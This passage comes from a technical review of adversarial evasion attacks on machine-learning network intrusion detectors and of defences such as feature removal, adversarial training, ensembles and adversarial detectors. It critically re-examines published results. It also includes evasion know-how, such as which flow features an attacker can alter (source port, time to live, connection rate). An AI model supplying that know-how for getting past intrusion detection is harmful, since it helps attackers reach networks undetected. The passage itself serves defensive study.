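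The toy classifier shows how this last version can fail. Suppose the defender replaces the scaled byte rate with its training average of 0.25. The delayed password-guessing flow, which previously scored 0.33, now scores 0.57 and triggers an alert. However, an ordinary flow with a packet rate and byte rate of 0.10 each, which used to score 0.23, now also scores 0.57. The classifier learned its weights when the byte rate helped distinguish attacks from ordinary traffic, and it now adds the same large amount to every flow's score. Retraining would let it rely on other features.

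elShehaby and Matrawy measured the cost on unaltered traffic with four classifiers and three datasets, the third being a collection of malware traffic captures called MCFP. They report F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of alerts that correspond to real attacks. The table gives some of their results with both high and medium features removed or masked.

| Version | Neural network, UNSW-NB15 | Random forest, UNSW-NB15 | Neural network, MCFP | Support vector machine, MCFP |
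|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.9557 | 0.9607 | 0.9995 | 0.9852 |
| Removal | 0.9544 | 0.9585 | 0.9990 | 0.9891 |
| Masking in training and use | 0.9543 | 0.9588 | 0.9995 | 0.9842 |
| Masking only at inference | 0.9483 | 0.9408 | 0.9798 | 0.4416 |

Removal and full masking barely reduce performance on these datasets. For the neural network on UNSW-NB15, the score falls from 0.9557 to 0.9544, which corresponds to an increase from about 92 to 95 false alarms for every 1,000 attacks caught. Masking only at inference raises the number of false alarms to 109.

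Masking only at inference hurt other detectors much more. On MCFP, the support vector machine's recall fell to 0.306, so it missed 69% of the malicious flows. elShehaby and Matrawy brought its F1 for malicious traffic back to 0.82 by reweighting the classes, calibrating the scores and adjusting the alert threshold, but this was still well below the original 0.9852. These repairs need labelled data and tuning, which takes away some of the convenience of not retraining. On the improved CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a random forest that had caught every attack missed about 5% of them after masking. It missed 0.15% when only the high-rated features were masked.

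A defender considering masking features only at inference should therefore measure recall on their own detector first. If there is time to retrain, these results give little reason to choose this option.

### What the zero success rates mean

All three versions of the defence reduced the measured attack success rate to 0%. In the traffic-space test, elShehaby and Matrawy used an attack by Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi that adds a small amount of random padding to packets and requires no knowledge of the detector or queries to it. Before the defence, the attack succeeded on 22.5% of TCP and 39.4% of UDP flows against a support vector machine, and on 38.4% of UDP flows against a convolutional neural network. The success rate was already 0% for the other five combinations of classifier and protocol, so the defence could lower it in only three of the eight comparisons.

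The zeros in those three follow almost directly from the design. Padding changes byte counts and packet sizes, and the defence removes those features. If the replies stay the same, the remaining features are the same before and after padding, so the classifier must give both versions the same score. These results confirm that the defence works against the changes it anticipates, but they do not test it against an attacker who knows which features remain and changes them.

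In elShehaby and Matrawy's study, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of all attempts in which the classifier labelled the original flow correctly and the altered flow incorrectly. If a classifier already misses 69% of malicious flows, even an attack that reversed every correct detection would have an ASR of only 31%. The support vector machine with masking only at inference had an ASR of 0% on MCFP, but it missed more than two-thirds of the unaltered malicious flows. An ASR calculated this way is useful only alongside the recall on unaltered traffic.

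The second test used feature-space attacks under the limits set out in *Constraining Adversarial Attacks on Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Alhussien, Aleroud and colleagues, 2024). The paper specifies which features an attacker can change, which values are valid, how features depend on each other and how far the overall distribution may shift. Under these limits, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from repeated queries succeeded on 897 of 4,533 UNSW-NB15 samples (19.8%). Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack, which searches for the smallest change that alters the classifier's decision, succeeded on 2,706 (59.7%). Masking only at inference reduced both rates to zero, even when the masks covered just the high-rated features. Adversarial training reduced them to 0.81% and 3.89%.

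elShehaby and Matrawy do not describe rerunning either attack against the masked classifier. If they applied the masks to samples crafted against the original one, the test would show that those particular samples stop working. It would not show what the attacks could achieve after adjusting to the masks. They also argue that resisting an attack in feature space implies resisting more realistic attacks in traffic space, since real traffic imposes further restrictions. That argument fails if the feature-space attack may not touch something that a real attacker can change, such as the number of replies or a port.

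### Letting a simulated attack choose the features

Han and colleagues decide which features to delete by attacking their own detector, a method that they call adversarial feature reduction. Their attack, described earlier, looks for altered traffic whose features lie close to a benign-scoring target. Afterwards, they calculate how much of the distance to the target each feature covered:

r = 1 − (distance left after the attack) / (distance at the start)

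If a feature starts at 10, has a target of 2 and ends at 4, it has covered 6 of the 8 units, so r is 0.75. A second feature with the same start and target that only reaches 9 has an r of 0.125.

If the altered traffic evaded the detector, Han and colleagues subtract r from the feature's robustness score. If it did not, they add 1 − r. They then average over all the rows. Suppose two rows changed these two features by the same amounts, but only one row evaded detection. The first feature's score is (−0.75 + 0.25)/2 = −0.25, and the second's is (−0.125 + 0.875)/2 = 0.375, so the first is the better candidate for deletion. In their experiments, they deleted the lowest-scoring 20% of Kitsune's features.

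Another of their findings helps explain why such a small cut might matter. Kitsune divides its features into groups and gives each group to a separate autoencoder. The 10% of features that the attack exploited most were spread over more than half the groups, so changing a few features could mislead much of the detector.

Han and colleagues' main result is that the evasion rate fell "by >50% in most cases". They measure the fall as ΔMER, the decline in the share of originally detected malicious traffic that evades detection. This definition suggests that the 50% is a difference in percentage points, but the wording would also fit a fall of more than half, and the paper plots the individual declines without listing their values. The table gives the upper limit on the remaining evasion rate under each reading, assuming that the defence faced the strongest version of the attack, in which the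 attacker knows all the features and has the larger budget.

| Attack | Evasion before | Remaining if it fell by over half | Remaining if it fell by over 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 99.4% | Below 49.7% | Below 49.4% |
| Fuzzing | 98.7% | Below 49.3% | Below 48.7% |
| Port scan | 97.7% | Below 48.8% | Below 47.7% |
| SSDP flood | 78.5% | Below 39.3% | Below 28.5% |
| Password guessing | 71.8% | Below 35.9% | Below 21.8% |
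| DDoS | 55.9% | Below 28.0% | Below 5.9% |

For the first three attacks the two readings hardly differ, and under both, nearly half of the traffic could get through. They differ most for DDoS, where the limit is either 28% or 6%. "Most cases" presumably means at least four of the six, so the statement sets no limit for one or two attacks. The true figures could be much lower than these limits, but the headline claim alone is not enough to justify approving a detector.

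Han and colleagues compared choosing features by their exposure to the attack with two other defences. The first used Lasso, a standard method that drops the features contributing least to detection, to keep 80% of the features. This sometimes reduced evasion too, so part of the benefit of removing exposed features may come from having fewer features, but choosing features by their exposure worked better. The second, adversarial training, had a limited and unstable effect, and the retrained classifier still used features that the attack could change. None of the three defences changed the detector's F1 on ordinary traffic by more than about 5%.

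This method is limited partly by its fixed 20% cut, which may be too small. In the improved CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a fifth of the features is about 18, but 31 have high perturb-ability ratings, so at least 13 of those would remain. The problem is worse in Kitsune, whose features all summarise packet size, count and timing over different time windows, so features closely related to a deleted one may remain. Removing everything the sender can influence would probably leave Kitsune with very few features.

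The other limit is that the same attack was used to choose which features to delete and to test the result. An attacker who made different alterations might have changed features that were not deleted. The perturb-ability score does not depend on a particular attack because it is based on general reasoning about networks, but that reasoning can be wrong in ways that a real attack would reveal. A defender could use both methods, first removing features by reasoning and then running an attack to see which of the remaining ones change.

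### Features that remain exploitable

Sheatsley and colleagues found that changing five randomly selected features gave attackers a 50% success rate, which casts doubt on any defence that leaves a few features exposed. elShehaby and Matrawy reply that those attacks edited the classifier's inputs, not real traffic, and that their method probably leaves an attacker fewer than five features to change. This reply holds only if the low ratings are correct for the attacker in question, and several of them look doubtful.

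The clearest case is the source port, which Debicha and colleagues list as unmodifiable. The PS₁ rule gives every port number a zero. That makes sense for a destination port, since a password guesser has to contact the port where the login service is listening. But the sender's machine picks the source port for each new connection, and most services work equally well with any of them. If PS₁ is 1 instead of 0, PS₂ is also 1 because the source port has 65,536 possible values. PS₄ and PS₅ are 1 as well, so the score is at least 0.87 and the feature moves from the low class to the high one. An attacker could easily evade a classifier that had learned to associate certain source ports with an attack tool.

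The sender also sets the starting value of a packet's time to live, a counter that each router lowers by one to stop packets circulating forever. *Comprehensive Botnet Detection by Mitigating Adversarial Attacks* (2024) tests botnet features one at a time, crafting altered samples against a neural network and trying them on a decision tree. Changing the time to live, in either direction of the flow, caused the tree to misclassify samples under both attack methods. Changing the duration had little effect under one method but raised the tree's error rate to 35% under the other.

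These changes were made in feature space, so they show which features the classifiers relied on, not which ones an attacker could change. For example, an outsider can choose the time to live of the packets it sends but not of the replies. The results also varied with the data. On one dataset, the source's hop count (the number of routers its packets had passed) was hard to exploit with the first method, but elsewhere in the study changing it made the tree misclassify traffic 93% of the time. A defender should therefore test a list of safe features from another network before using it.

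An attacker can also change features that summarise several connections, without altering any packets. One such feature in UNSW-NB15 counts how many of the last 100 connections came from the same source address. The PS₄ rule treats these as features the attacker cannot change unless they correlate with something in the attacker's direction, but an attacker can lower this count by connecting less often. Suppose a password guesser opens 10 connections per second on a network where everyone else combined opens 50. The guesser accounts for about 17 of the last 100 connections. Slowing to one connection per second reduces that to about 2, but the attack then takes ten times as long, which would be too slow for some attackers. Spreading the guesses over several addresses would lower the count without that delay.

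Han and colleagues note that unpredictable background traffic can disrupt an altered attack, but only for features grouped by destination alone, and Kitsune has none of these. A busy server's total traffic depends on all its visitors, so any one attacker controls less of it. Such features may be worth adding if they still reveal the attack when the server is busy.

The largest gap is attackers who control both ends of a connection, such as a botnet operator who also runs the server that the infected machines contact. For this attacker, PS₄ should be 1 for the return direction, which would raise the score of the smallest reply packet from 0 in the earlier table to 1. The operator can also choose the server's port and may be able to rent a server in another country, so the PS₁ zeros for the destination's port and address no longer hold.

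| Feature | Outsider guessing passwords | Botnet operator controlling both ends |
|---|---|---|
| Duration, source packets and source bytes | Changes directly | Changes directly |
| Totals and rates | Changes through the features above | Changes through the features above |
| Source port | Chooses | Chooses |
| Destination port | Has to match the service | Chooses |
| Destination packets and bytes | Influences only by what it sends | Changes directly |
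| Recent connections from the same address | Changes by slowing down or using more addresses | Changes by slowing down or using more machines |
| Protocol | Has to match the service | Chooses one that both ends support |

The malicious traffic in the MCFP padding test comes from malware. Where the malware was contacting its operator's server, the operator could have changed features that the defence kept as safe. The attack used only padding, so the 0% result does not show how well the defence would work against an operator who changed those features.

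Defenders should therefore specify the attacker before choosing features. If they are mainly worried about scans from outside the network, they can reasonably keep features of the replies, after checking how much an outsider's requests influence those features. A detector meant to catch botnet control traffic cannot rely on reply features in the same way, and may need information from outside the flow, such as which program on the machine opened the connection.

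### Fewer features and transferred attacks

Removing features can also hinder attackers who work on a surrogate model. *Toward Realistic Adversarial Attacks in IDS* (2025) lists the conditions that make attacks more likely to transfer between two models: they use overlapping features, give those features similar importance, have similar designs, and learn from similar data. An attacker who guesses that a detector uses duration, packet counts and byte counts will build a surrogate around those features. If the detector uses neither those features nor anything calculated from them, much of what the attacker learns from the surrogate will be useless.

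Adeke, Liu and colleagues (2025) study this relationship between feature selection and transfer in *Investigating the Impact of Feature Selection on Adversarial Transferability in Intrusion Detection System*. Selection need not always favour the defender. Two teams that select the most informative features from similar data may end up with much the same list, and an attacker who follows the defender's procedure would then have a better surrogate than one who guessed. A defender can judge a particular selection by repeating the surrogate test described earlier, with one surrogate built on the full set of common features and another on the reduced set.

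*A Random Deep Feature Selection Approach To Mitigate Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Nowroozi, 2025) proposes selecting features at random, which prevents an attacker from working out the selection by following the defender's reasoning. Random selection hides the features but does not make them harder to change. A single delay alters several features at once, so any selection containing one of them would still be exposed to it. Han and colleagues' botnet results with unknown features suggest the same. Random selection would probably work better if the defender first removed the features that the attacker can easily change.

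### Whether the remaining features detect attacks

The case for removing these features depends heavily on F1 staying almost the same afterwards. elShehaby and Matrawy suggest that researchers may have been using more features than they need. That may be true, but a near-perfect score on few features can also come from a shortcut, a quirk of how the dataset was recorded that separates attacks from benign traffic. For example, if a few machines launched all the recorded attacks, an address or port might identify those machines.

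elShehaby and Matrawy were aware of this danger. They discarded flow identifiers and timestamps, and replaced destination addresses with broader information such as the region. In a small test network, though, even a region might single out the attacking or victim machines. After removal, their neural network, support vector machine and convolutional network all had an F1 of 0.9543 or 0.9544 on UNSW-NB15. Such close agreement between different kinds of classifier could mean that the remaining features capture real attack behaviour, but a shortcut would produce the same pattern.

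Testing on a second dataset can help to tell the two apart. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* reports the effects of removing suspected shortcut features, in three increasingly strict versions, from the input to XGBoost, a classifier built from many decision trees. The researchers trained it on UNSW-NB15 and tested it on that dataset and on one from the CIC series.

| Features removed | F1 on the same dataset | F1 on the other dataset |
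|---|---|---|
| Fewest (set A) | About 0.997 | 0.049 |
| More (set B) | About 0.997 | 0.028 |
| Most (set C) | About 0.997 | 0.812 |

The score on the original dataset barely changed, while the score on the other dataset ranged from almost zero to 0.81. Removing more features did not reliably help, since set B did worse than set A. The researchers conclude that the misleading information was spread across many features, beyond the time-to-live and packet-length features they had suspected.

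Even set C worked in only one direction. XGBoost trained on the CIC dataset had an F1 of 0.073 on UNSW-NB15. Differences between the two networks and their attacks could account for some of these failures, so a low score does not prove that a shortcut was to blame. Still, testing only on the original dataset would not have revealed the problem.

*Exploring Robust Intrusion Detection* (2026) found similar difficulties in detecting botnets on internet-connected devices. Models trained on one set of networks and devices generalised poorly to another, and performance also depended considerably on the classifier. A feature set that works with a random forest may therefore fail with a neural network, so a defender who changes the feature set or the classifier should repeat the test.

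This test takes the least work if it is run after removing the features and before simulating any evasion, using labelled traffic from a second network. It should measure recall separately for each type of attack, because removing features may lower overall recall only slightly while causing the detector to miss one type completely. With set B, XGBoost missed 98.5% of the attacks in the second dataset, so an attacker there would not have needed to alter any traffic.

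## Adversarial training and ensembles

Some detectors, such as Kitsune, need features that an attacker can change. A defender can try to make such a detector harder to evade by training its classifier on altered attacks or by combining several classifiers. Both methods can lower the evasion rate, but the measured benefit depends heavily on how closely the test attacks resemble the ones used in training.

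### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training adjusts a classifier's parameters until it makes few errors on recorded traffic. Adversarial training adjusts them so that it also makes few errors on altered versions of that traffic. Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, give the standard objective:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

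Here x is a scaled row of features, y is the correct label and f_θ is the classifier with parameters θ. The loss L grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label. δ is the alteration to x, and the condition ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε limits the change in each feature to ε. E is the average over the training data. The inner maximisation finds the alteration that increases the current classifier's loss most, and the outer minimisation changes the parameters to reduce the resulting loss.

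A common loss for a malicious flow is −ln(score). The toy classifier from the first section gives the password guesser's flow a score of 0.86, so the loss is 0.15. With ε = 0.1, the worst alteration lowers both scaled rates by 0.1, which cuts the score to 0.45 and raises the loss to 0.80. Training can reduce that loss by changing the constant in z = 10p + 10b − 3.2 from −3.2 to −2.2. The altered row then scores 0.69 and triggers an alert. However, an ordinary flow with both rates at 0.12 now scores 0.55 instead of 0.31, which causes a false alarm. A classifier with more features could avoid some of these false alarms by relying more on features that the alteration does not change.

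When training changes the classifier's parameters, a different alteration may become the most damaging. The full procedure therefore repeats the attack on every batch of training data, as Nasir and colleagues do. A version that needs less computation generates altered samples once, against a fixed classifier, and adds them to the training data with the correct labels. This can repair weaknesses in the old classifier but does not test for new ones that retraining creates.

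### Which samples to train on

The choice of attack determines which weaknesses adversarial training exposes. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, whereas projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones and pulls back any feature that exceeds the perturbation limit. A classifier trained only on FGSM samples may learn to classify the one point that FGSM reaches correctly but still misclassify other points within the same limit.

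Samples made in feature space may also contain impossible values, such as 40.3 packets or a protocol number between 6 (TCP) and 17 (UDP). The classifier may learn to recognise these values instead of the attack. It would then detect altered rows in the laboratory but miss altered traffic, whose feature values are always possible.

The obvious remedy is to alter packets, extract their features and train the classifier on them. This takes much more computation, because every candidate alteration has to pass through the feature extractor. The full procedure would repeat that work each time the classifier changed.

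The limit on the size of changes should come from the attacker specification. Too small a limit leaves out realistic changes, such as the delay that moved the toy flow's byte rate by 0.15. Too large a limit makes malicious rows overlap with ordinary traffic and causes false alarms. Using the same ε for every feature can cause both problems, since an outside password guesser may be able to double a flow's duration but cannot change its destination port.

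### When voting helps

An ensemble combines the decisions of several classifiers. It cannot resist evasion if the same altered sample misleads too many of them. Suppose each of three detectors labels 30% of altered malicious samples as benign. The table shows how often the ensemble makes the same error under two voting rules.

| Which samples evade the detectors | Majority decides | Benign only if all three agree |
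|---|---|---|
| The same samples evade all three | 30% | 30% |
| The detectors fail independently | 21.6% | 2.7% |
| No sample evades more than one | 0% | 0% |
| Every evading sample evades exactly two | 45% | 0% |

In the last row, a majority vote does worse than any single detector. The unanimous rule never has a higher evasion rate than its best member, but it can add false alarms because it raises an alert whenever any member does.

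Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms*, tested the unanimous rule as part of a framework called TIKI-TAKA. They trained three neural detectors on CSE-CIC-IDS2018: a simple feed-forward network, a convolutional network, and a convolutional network with recurrent layers. All three classified 98.7% of flows correctly. They then attacked the detectors with 50,000 malicious flows, using five black-box methods that rely only on whether a flow passes. The highest ASR was 35.7%.

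Zhang and colleagues describe the changed features as time-based, but the 22 features include packet and byte counts. In the version that only separates malicious from benign traffic, the gaps between packets changed by about 2% on average and one of the sender's packet counts by 11.5%. All the changes were in feature space, and some affected features of the victim's replies.

This attacker was weak because it could not change any feature by more than 20%, so a password guesser could stretch a 2-second flow only to 2.4 seconds. But the number of queries it could make was unrealistically high. The most efficient method needed about 360 queries for each successful sample, and the other four averaged between 9,000 and 95,000. NetMasquerade needed only 1,000 to 2,000 probes to learn a method that it could reuse.

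The next table shows the effects of voting and of the adversarial training described below. The single-detector figures are averages over the three detectors.

| Attack | Single detectors | Voting | Single detectors, retrained | Voting, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 30.9% | 13.9% | 19.5% | 13.4% |
| Opt-Attack | 26.1% | 9.7% | 18.7% | 13.3% |
| HopSkipJump | 30.5% | 12.1% | 19.5% | 11.7% |
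| Boundary | 30.2% | 8.0% | 19.5% | 8.1% |
| NES | 16.7% | 11.2% | 17.2% | 13.3% |

Voting helped against every attack, though less than it would have if the detectors had failed independently. Against Pointwise, independent failures would have left an ASR of about 3%, compared with the measured 13.9%. The detectors shared some weaknesses, and 22% to 70% of the samples that evaded one also evaded another, depending on the pair. The attacks also ran directly against the vote, so they could search for samples that evaded all three.

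Voting raised false alarms slightly. Precision fell from about 0.968 to 0.964, which corresponds to a rise in false alarms from roughly 0.6% to 0.7% of benign flows. The detectors probably made many of the same mistakes on benign traffic, which would have limited this increase. Their shared weaknesses also limited the benefit of voting.

Two of the fourteen traffic types, a flood and the infiltration traffic, accounted for about 13 of the 13.9 percentage points of evasion that remained against Pointwise. The flood still evaded detection 68% of the time and the infiltration traffic 56%, while the botnet did so less than 1% of the time.

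When the detectors had to name the type of attack, each labelled over 90% of the unaltered infiltration flows benign, so voting among them could not correct the problem. Zhang and colleagues traced it to three timing features that they had removed because an attacker might change them. Restoring one of these, the total time between packets in the return direction, raised the detection rate to over 97%.

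### Why studies of ensembles disagree

Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, found much less benefit from voting. Alatawi trained fifteen detectors on 6.3 million records from NF-UQ-NIDS, which combines several public datasets in a common flow format, then attacked them with samples crafted against one of the fifteen, a feed-forward neural network.

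The ensembles combined nine detectors that did well on unaltered traffic. The attack success rate was 0.60 with a majority vote, 0.55 when the ensemble averaged its members' scores, and 0.52 when another classifier learned to combine their outputs. The fifteen single detectors averaged 0.56.

The detectors' recall figures help to explain this. The test set contained 230,879 ordinary malicious flows and 205,224 altered ones. A random forest caught 97% of the ordinary flows but only 65% of the two groups together, which implies that about 71% of the altered flows evaded it. The same calculation gives evasion rates above 60% for five of the nine members, enough to form a majority. Four of those five were closely related decision-tree methods, and the fifth was the neural network used to generate the altered flows. LightGBM, which builds a series of trees that each correct earlier errors, missed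 only about 25% of the altered flows, but a majority vote could overrule it.

Alatawi also describes two older studies that differ on whether ensembles are more robust. Rigaki and Garcia tested a decision tree, a support vector machine, a random forest and a voting ensemble against FGSM and JSMA, an attack that changes the few most influential features. The ensemble did not necessarily do better than its members. In a later study, presented in 2021, Debicha and colleagues tested five classifiers against FGSM and PGD and found that ensembles were more robust.

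The two results are compatible because they involve different classifiers and attacks. Debicha and colleagues' set included logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis, which draw simpler boundaries than a random forest and may have failed on different samples. Alatawi likewise attributes the disagreement to the choice of members, their diversity, the attacks and the test procedure. However, different types of classifier can still share many failures, as Zhang and colleagues' three networks did despite their quite different designs.

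Before building an ensemble, a defender can measure how often the same altered samples evade several detectors. The defender records which detectors miss each sample, then applies the voting rule to those records to estimate the ensemble's evasion rate. This takes little extra work, but it gives only a lower limit, because an attacker who targets the ensemble can look for samples that evade all its members.

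### Retraining the detectors in an ensemble

Zhang and colleagues next tried ensemble adversarial training, in which each detector learns from samples crafted against all the detectors. They used FGSM and two multi-step versions of it to produce almost 3.5 million altered samples from 250,000 malicious flows. Since a defender cannot know which features an attacker will change, they allowed any feature to change by up to 20% and accepted that some samples would not be valid traffic. They then tested the retrained detectors with the same five black-box attacks as before, which they had not used to generate training samples.

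Retraining lowered the single detectors' ASR from 27% to 19% on average over the five attacks. Two of the paper's plots give different ASRs for the vote before retraining, but on either plot's figures, retraining never lowered the vote's ASR by as much as one percentage point. Against NES, which estimates gradients from repeated queries, retraining made the vote weaker and raised the recurrent detector's ASR from 6.3% to 18.8%.

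The ASR after retraining averaged about 17% across the paper's plotted values, which include the vote. The paper's text mistakenly gives this average as 5.78%, which is the average *reduction*, and so makes the results look better than they are.

Retraining also lowered the vote's precision to 0.943. If the test data had the same mix of traffic as the full dataset, about 1.1% of benign flows triggered false alarms after retraining, compared with 0.7% before. On a network with a million benign flows a day, retraining would add roughly 4,000 false alarms a day for almost no reduction in evasion. The paper's claim that its defences restore detection to nearly 100% for most types of malicious traffic also relies on a third defence, which checks for the attacker's repeated queries.

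### The adversarially trained ensemble that left 3%

Alatawi's best defence did far better, with an average ASR of 0.03. It combined many LightGBM models, some trained on different subsets of the data and others trained to correct earlier mistakes. Alatawi generated over a million altered samples with eight attacks: FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, JSMA, two forms of the Carlini–Wagner attack, HopSkipJump and ZOO, which estimates gradients from queries. About 80% of the samples were used for training and the rest for testing.

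Alatawi used the standard training method, except that altered attacks had their own label, "adversarial", instead of being labelled malicious. A sample counts as evading the detector only if the classifier labels it normal, so either of the other two labels is a success for the defender.

The abstract says the defence reduced the average ASR from 0.41 to 0.03, but the results section gives the starting figure as 0.56. The recall figures support 0.56. On average, the fifteen detectors caught 87% of ordinary malicious flows and 67% of the ordinary and altered flows together, which implies an ASR of about 0.55 on the altered ones.

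LightGBM's ASR before adversarial training, only about 0.25, is a better baseline for judging this defence than either figure, because the defence is built from LightGBM and both figures include much weaker detectors. However, LightGBM's balanced accuracy and recall imply that it flagged about 6% of normal flows, compared with about 1% for the random forest, so some of its resistance may have come from a general tendency to raise alerts.

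Most of the remaining improvement seems to have come from the training samples. On Alatawi's Robustness Index, which combines classification performance with ASR on a scale from 0 to 1, a single adversarially trained LightGBM scored 0.95 and the ensemble 0.98. A defender with limited computing power could get much of the measured benefit from the single model.

Adversarial training lowered the average ASR against the individual detectors to 0.25, but its effect also varied widely between attacks, as the table shows.

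| Attack | Plain ensembles | Adversarially trained detectors | Adversarially trained ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0 |
| FGSM | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Carlini–Wagner (limit on the largest change) | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0 |

Adversarial training worked very well against PGD and FGSM but left a higher ASR than the plain ensembles did against this form of the Carlini–Wagner attack. The final ensemble's ASR was 0.27 for ZOO and zero for the other seven attacks, so its average was only 0.03. An attacker who chose ZOO would still have succeeded more than a quarter of the time, even though the ensemble had trained on ZOO samples.

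The test also provides little evidence about other kinds of attack. Alatawi made all the changes in feature space, without requiring the rows to correspond to real traffic. The training and test samples came from the same eight methods, applied to the same neural network, and Alatawi did not rerun the attacks after the defence was in place. Alatawi limits the claim of robustness to this setting. The result shows that a classifier can learn to recognise these samples, which is much easier than resisting an attacker who makes new ones.

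### Results on altered traffic

Han and colleagues had far less favourable results. When they tested Kitsune against altered packets, adversarial training gave only limited and unstable protection. Their attack is guided by target rows that the detector scores as benign. They labelled 80% of these rows as malicious, retrained the detector on those and kept the other 20% for testing.

They explain that retraining makes it harder to generate suitable targets but does not stop the attacker from changing exposed features when altering the traffic. The altered traffic rarely matches its target exactly. Suppose the target has a scaled packet rate of 0.05, but the closest traffic the attacker can produce has a rate of 0.10. A complex classifier retrained on the target could learn that rows near 0.05 are malicious and still label the row at 0.10 benign, so the attacker's traffic would evade detection.

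This explanation fits the result, but the experiment does not isolate the cause. Kitsune normally trains only on benign traffic, so examples labelled malicious suit it less well than they suit a classifier trained on both kinds. Han and colleagues also trained on the targets rather than on rows extracted from altered traffic. Their result is therefore evidence against training on unrealistic samples, but it does not show how well training on realistic ones would work.

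### Adding layer-by-layer penalties

Nasir and colleagues extend adversarial training by looking inside the neural network. Each layer transforms the output of the one before, and a small change to the input can grow or shrink on the way through. Their method, LARAR, measures this with a vulnerability score for each layer:

score = average of ‖h(x_adv) − h(x)‖ / ‖h(x)‖

Here h(x) is the layer's output for the original row and h(x_adv) is its output for the altered one. If an alteration changes an output of length 10 by a distance of 2, the score is 0.2. LARAR adds these scores to the training loss, each multiplied by a weight that the network also learns. The weights are meant to penalise the more vulnerable layers more heavily. Small extra classifiers attached to each layer provide further training signals.

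The researchers tested a network with two hidden layers on UNSW-NB15. The table compares its accuracy with that of an ordinary network and one with conventional adversarial training.

| Method | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD | Transferred samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94.2% | 12.5% | 8.9% | 15.3% |
| Adversarial training | 94.9% | 27.0% | 28.7% | 38.3% |
| LARAR | 95.0% | 31.5% | 33.2% | 42.5% |

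LARAR improved accuracy by about 4 to 4.5 percentage points over conventional adversarial training against all three attacks, but made training 18% slower. The paper mostly reports these gains as relative improvements of 11% to 16%. Even with LARAR, the network was right only about a third of the time under PGD, while always choosing the more common label would have been right at least half the time.

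The paper's attack success rates, such as 66.8% for LARAR under PGD, are essentially 100% minus the accuracy, so they can include benign flows that the network misclassified as malicious. They are not comparable with Alatawi's rates, which count only altered attacks that were classified as normal.

It is also unclear why LARAR helped. The learned weights started at 1 and were meant to stay positive, but the update rule subtracts a positive amount at every step, and they ended at about −19. With a negative weight, a higher vulnerability score lowers the total loss, so the term rewards what it should penalise. The scores still fell during training, by 20% in one layer and 34% in the other, probably because other parts of the loss discourage changes in the network's outputs.

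The PGD test was weaker than its stated limit suggests. Each feature could change by up to 0.3, but ten steps of 0.01 can move it only 0.1 from its random starting point. Both adversarially trained networks did better against PGD than against the simpler FGSM, although a well-run PGD attack with the same limit should be at least as damaging. The adversarial training samples also came from PGD, so the networks may have learned to resist an incomplete search.

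### Recognising overfitting to the training attacks

A classifier has overfitted to its training attacks if it recognises the samples they produce but not the same traffic altered in other ways. Three of the experiments show that adversarial training helped less as the tests differed more from the training samples.

| Study | Source of training samples | Test | Average ASR of single detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
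| Alatawi | Eight feature-space attacks | The same eight attacks | Fell from 56% to 25% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Three gradient attacks | Five different attacks in feature space | Fell from 27% to 19% |
| Han and colleagues | Generated target rows | Altered traffic | Limited and unstable reduction |

The studies also used different detectors and data, so the comparison is only suggestive. A defender can test the same idea on one detector by leaving a whole attack method out of the training data and measuring its ASR. The omitted method should differ substantially from the others. PGD repeats the FGSM step, so stopping PGD after training on FGSM is weak evidence that a detector can stop unfamiliar attacks. A defender would learn more by training on gradient attacks and testing on attacks that use only pass-or-fail feedback, or by training on altered rows and testing on altered packets. A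 large gap between the ASRs for familiar and unfamiliar methods indicates overfitting.

The altered samples also contain traces of the attack that produced them, which is another warning sign. Alatawi trained a second classifier to identify the attack behind each altered sample, and it was right 97% of the time and almost perfect on FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and ZOO. The defence could have used the same traces to recognise altered flows, and a new attack might not leave them.

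To check for this, the defender can repair the impossible values in the test samples, by rounding packet counts and recalculating rates from the totals, and then measure the ASR again. If the ASR rises sharply, the classifier was probably relying on the impossible values. The repair can also change how malicious a row looks, so the defender should run the same comparison on the undefended detector.

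Replaying old samples can also make a retrained detector look more robust than it is. Before retraining, the five attacks had an average success rate (ASR) of 33.8% against Zhang and colleagues' feed-forward detector. The retrained detector still missed 40% of the samples that had succeeded, so a replay would have given an ASR of about 13.5%. When the attacks were rerun against the retrained detector, the ASR was 22.9%. A defender who has only replayed old samples should therefore rerun the attacks before relying on the result, even if the attacker in the test knows nothing about the defence.

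## Detecting altered traffic and disrupting probes

A defender can also add defences around the classifier without retraining it. A second model can check for signs of altered flows. A query detector can check for the many similar flows that an attacker sends while searching for one that gets through. The defender can also add noise to the features so that this search gives misleading results. These defences can raise their own false alarms, and some only affect attackers who probe the real detector.

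### A second model for altered flows

The second model, often called an adversarial detector, learns to separate altered flows from clean ones, which include benign and unaltered malicious traffic. The defender treats any flow the model flags as an attack. This works only if altered flows differ from clean ones in their features. In the toy example, the delayed password-guessing flow had a scaled packet rate of 0.10 and a scaled byte rate of 0.15. If an ordinary flow has the same two values, a model that uses only those features must flag both flows or neither.

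False alarms are a serious problem because the second model checks the flows that the classifier labelled benign, and almost all of them are. On a network with one million benign flows a day, a false-positive rate of 0.1% gives 1,000 false alerts a day. If an attacker sends 100 altered flows that day and the model catches 70, only about one alert in 15 is genuine. At five minutes per alert, checking the false ones would take analysts about 83 hours a day.

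Debicha and colleagues built a second model for Internet-of-Things networks and tested it against their own attack, which changes a flow's duration, source packets and source bytes. They split two public datasets, BoT-IoT and ToN-IoT, between the attacker and the defender. Each side trained four types of classifier, and the attacker used its own as surrogates.

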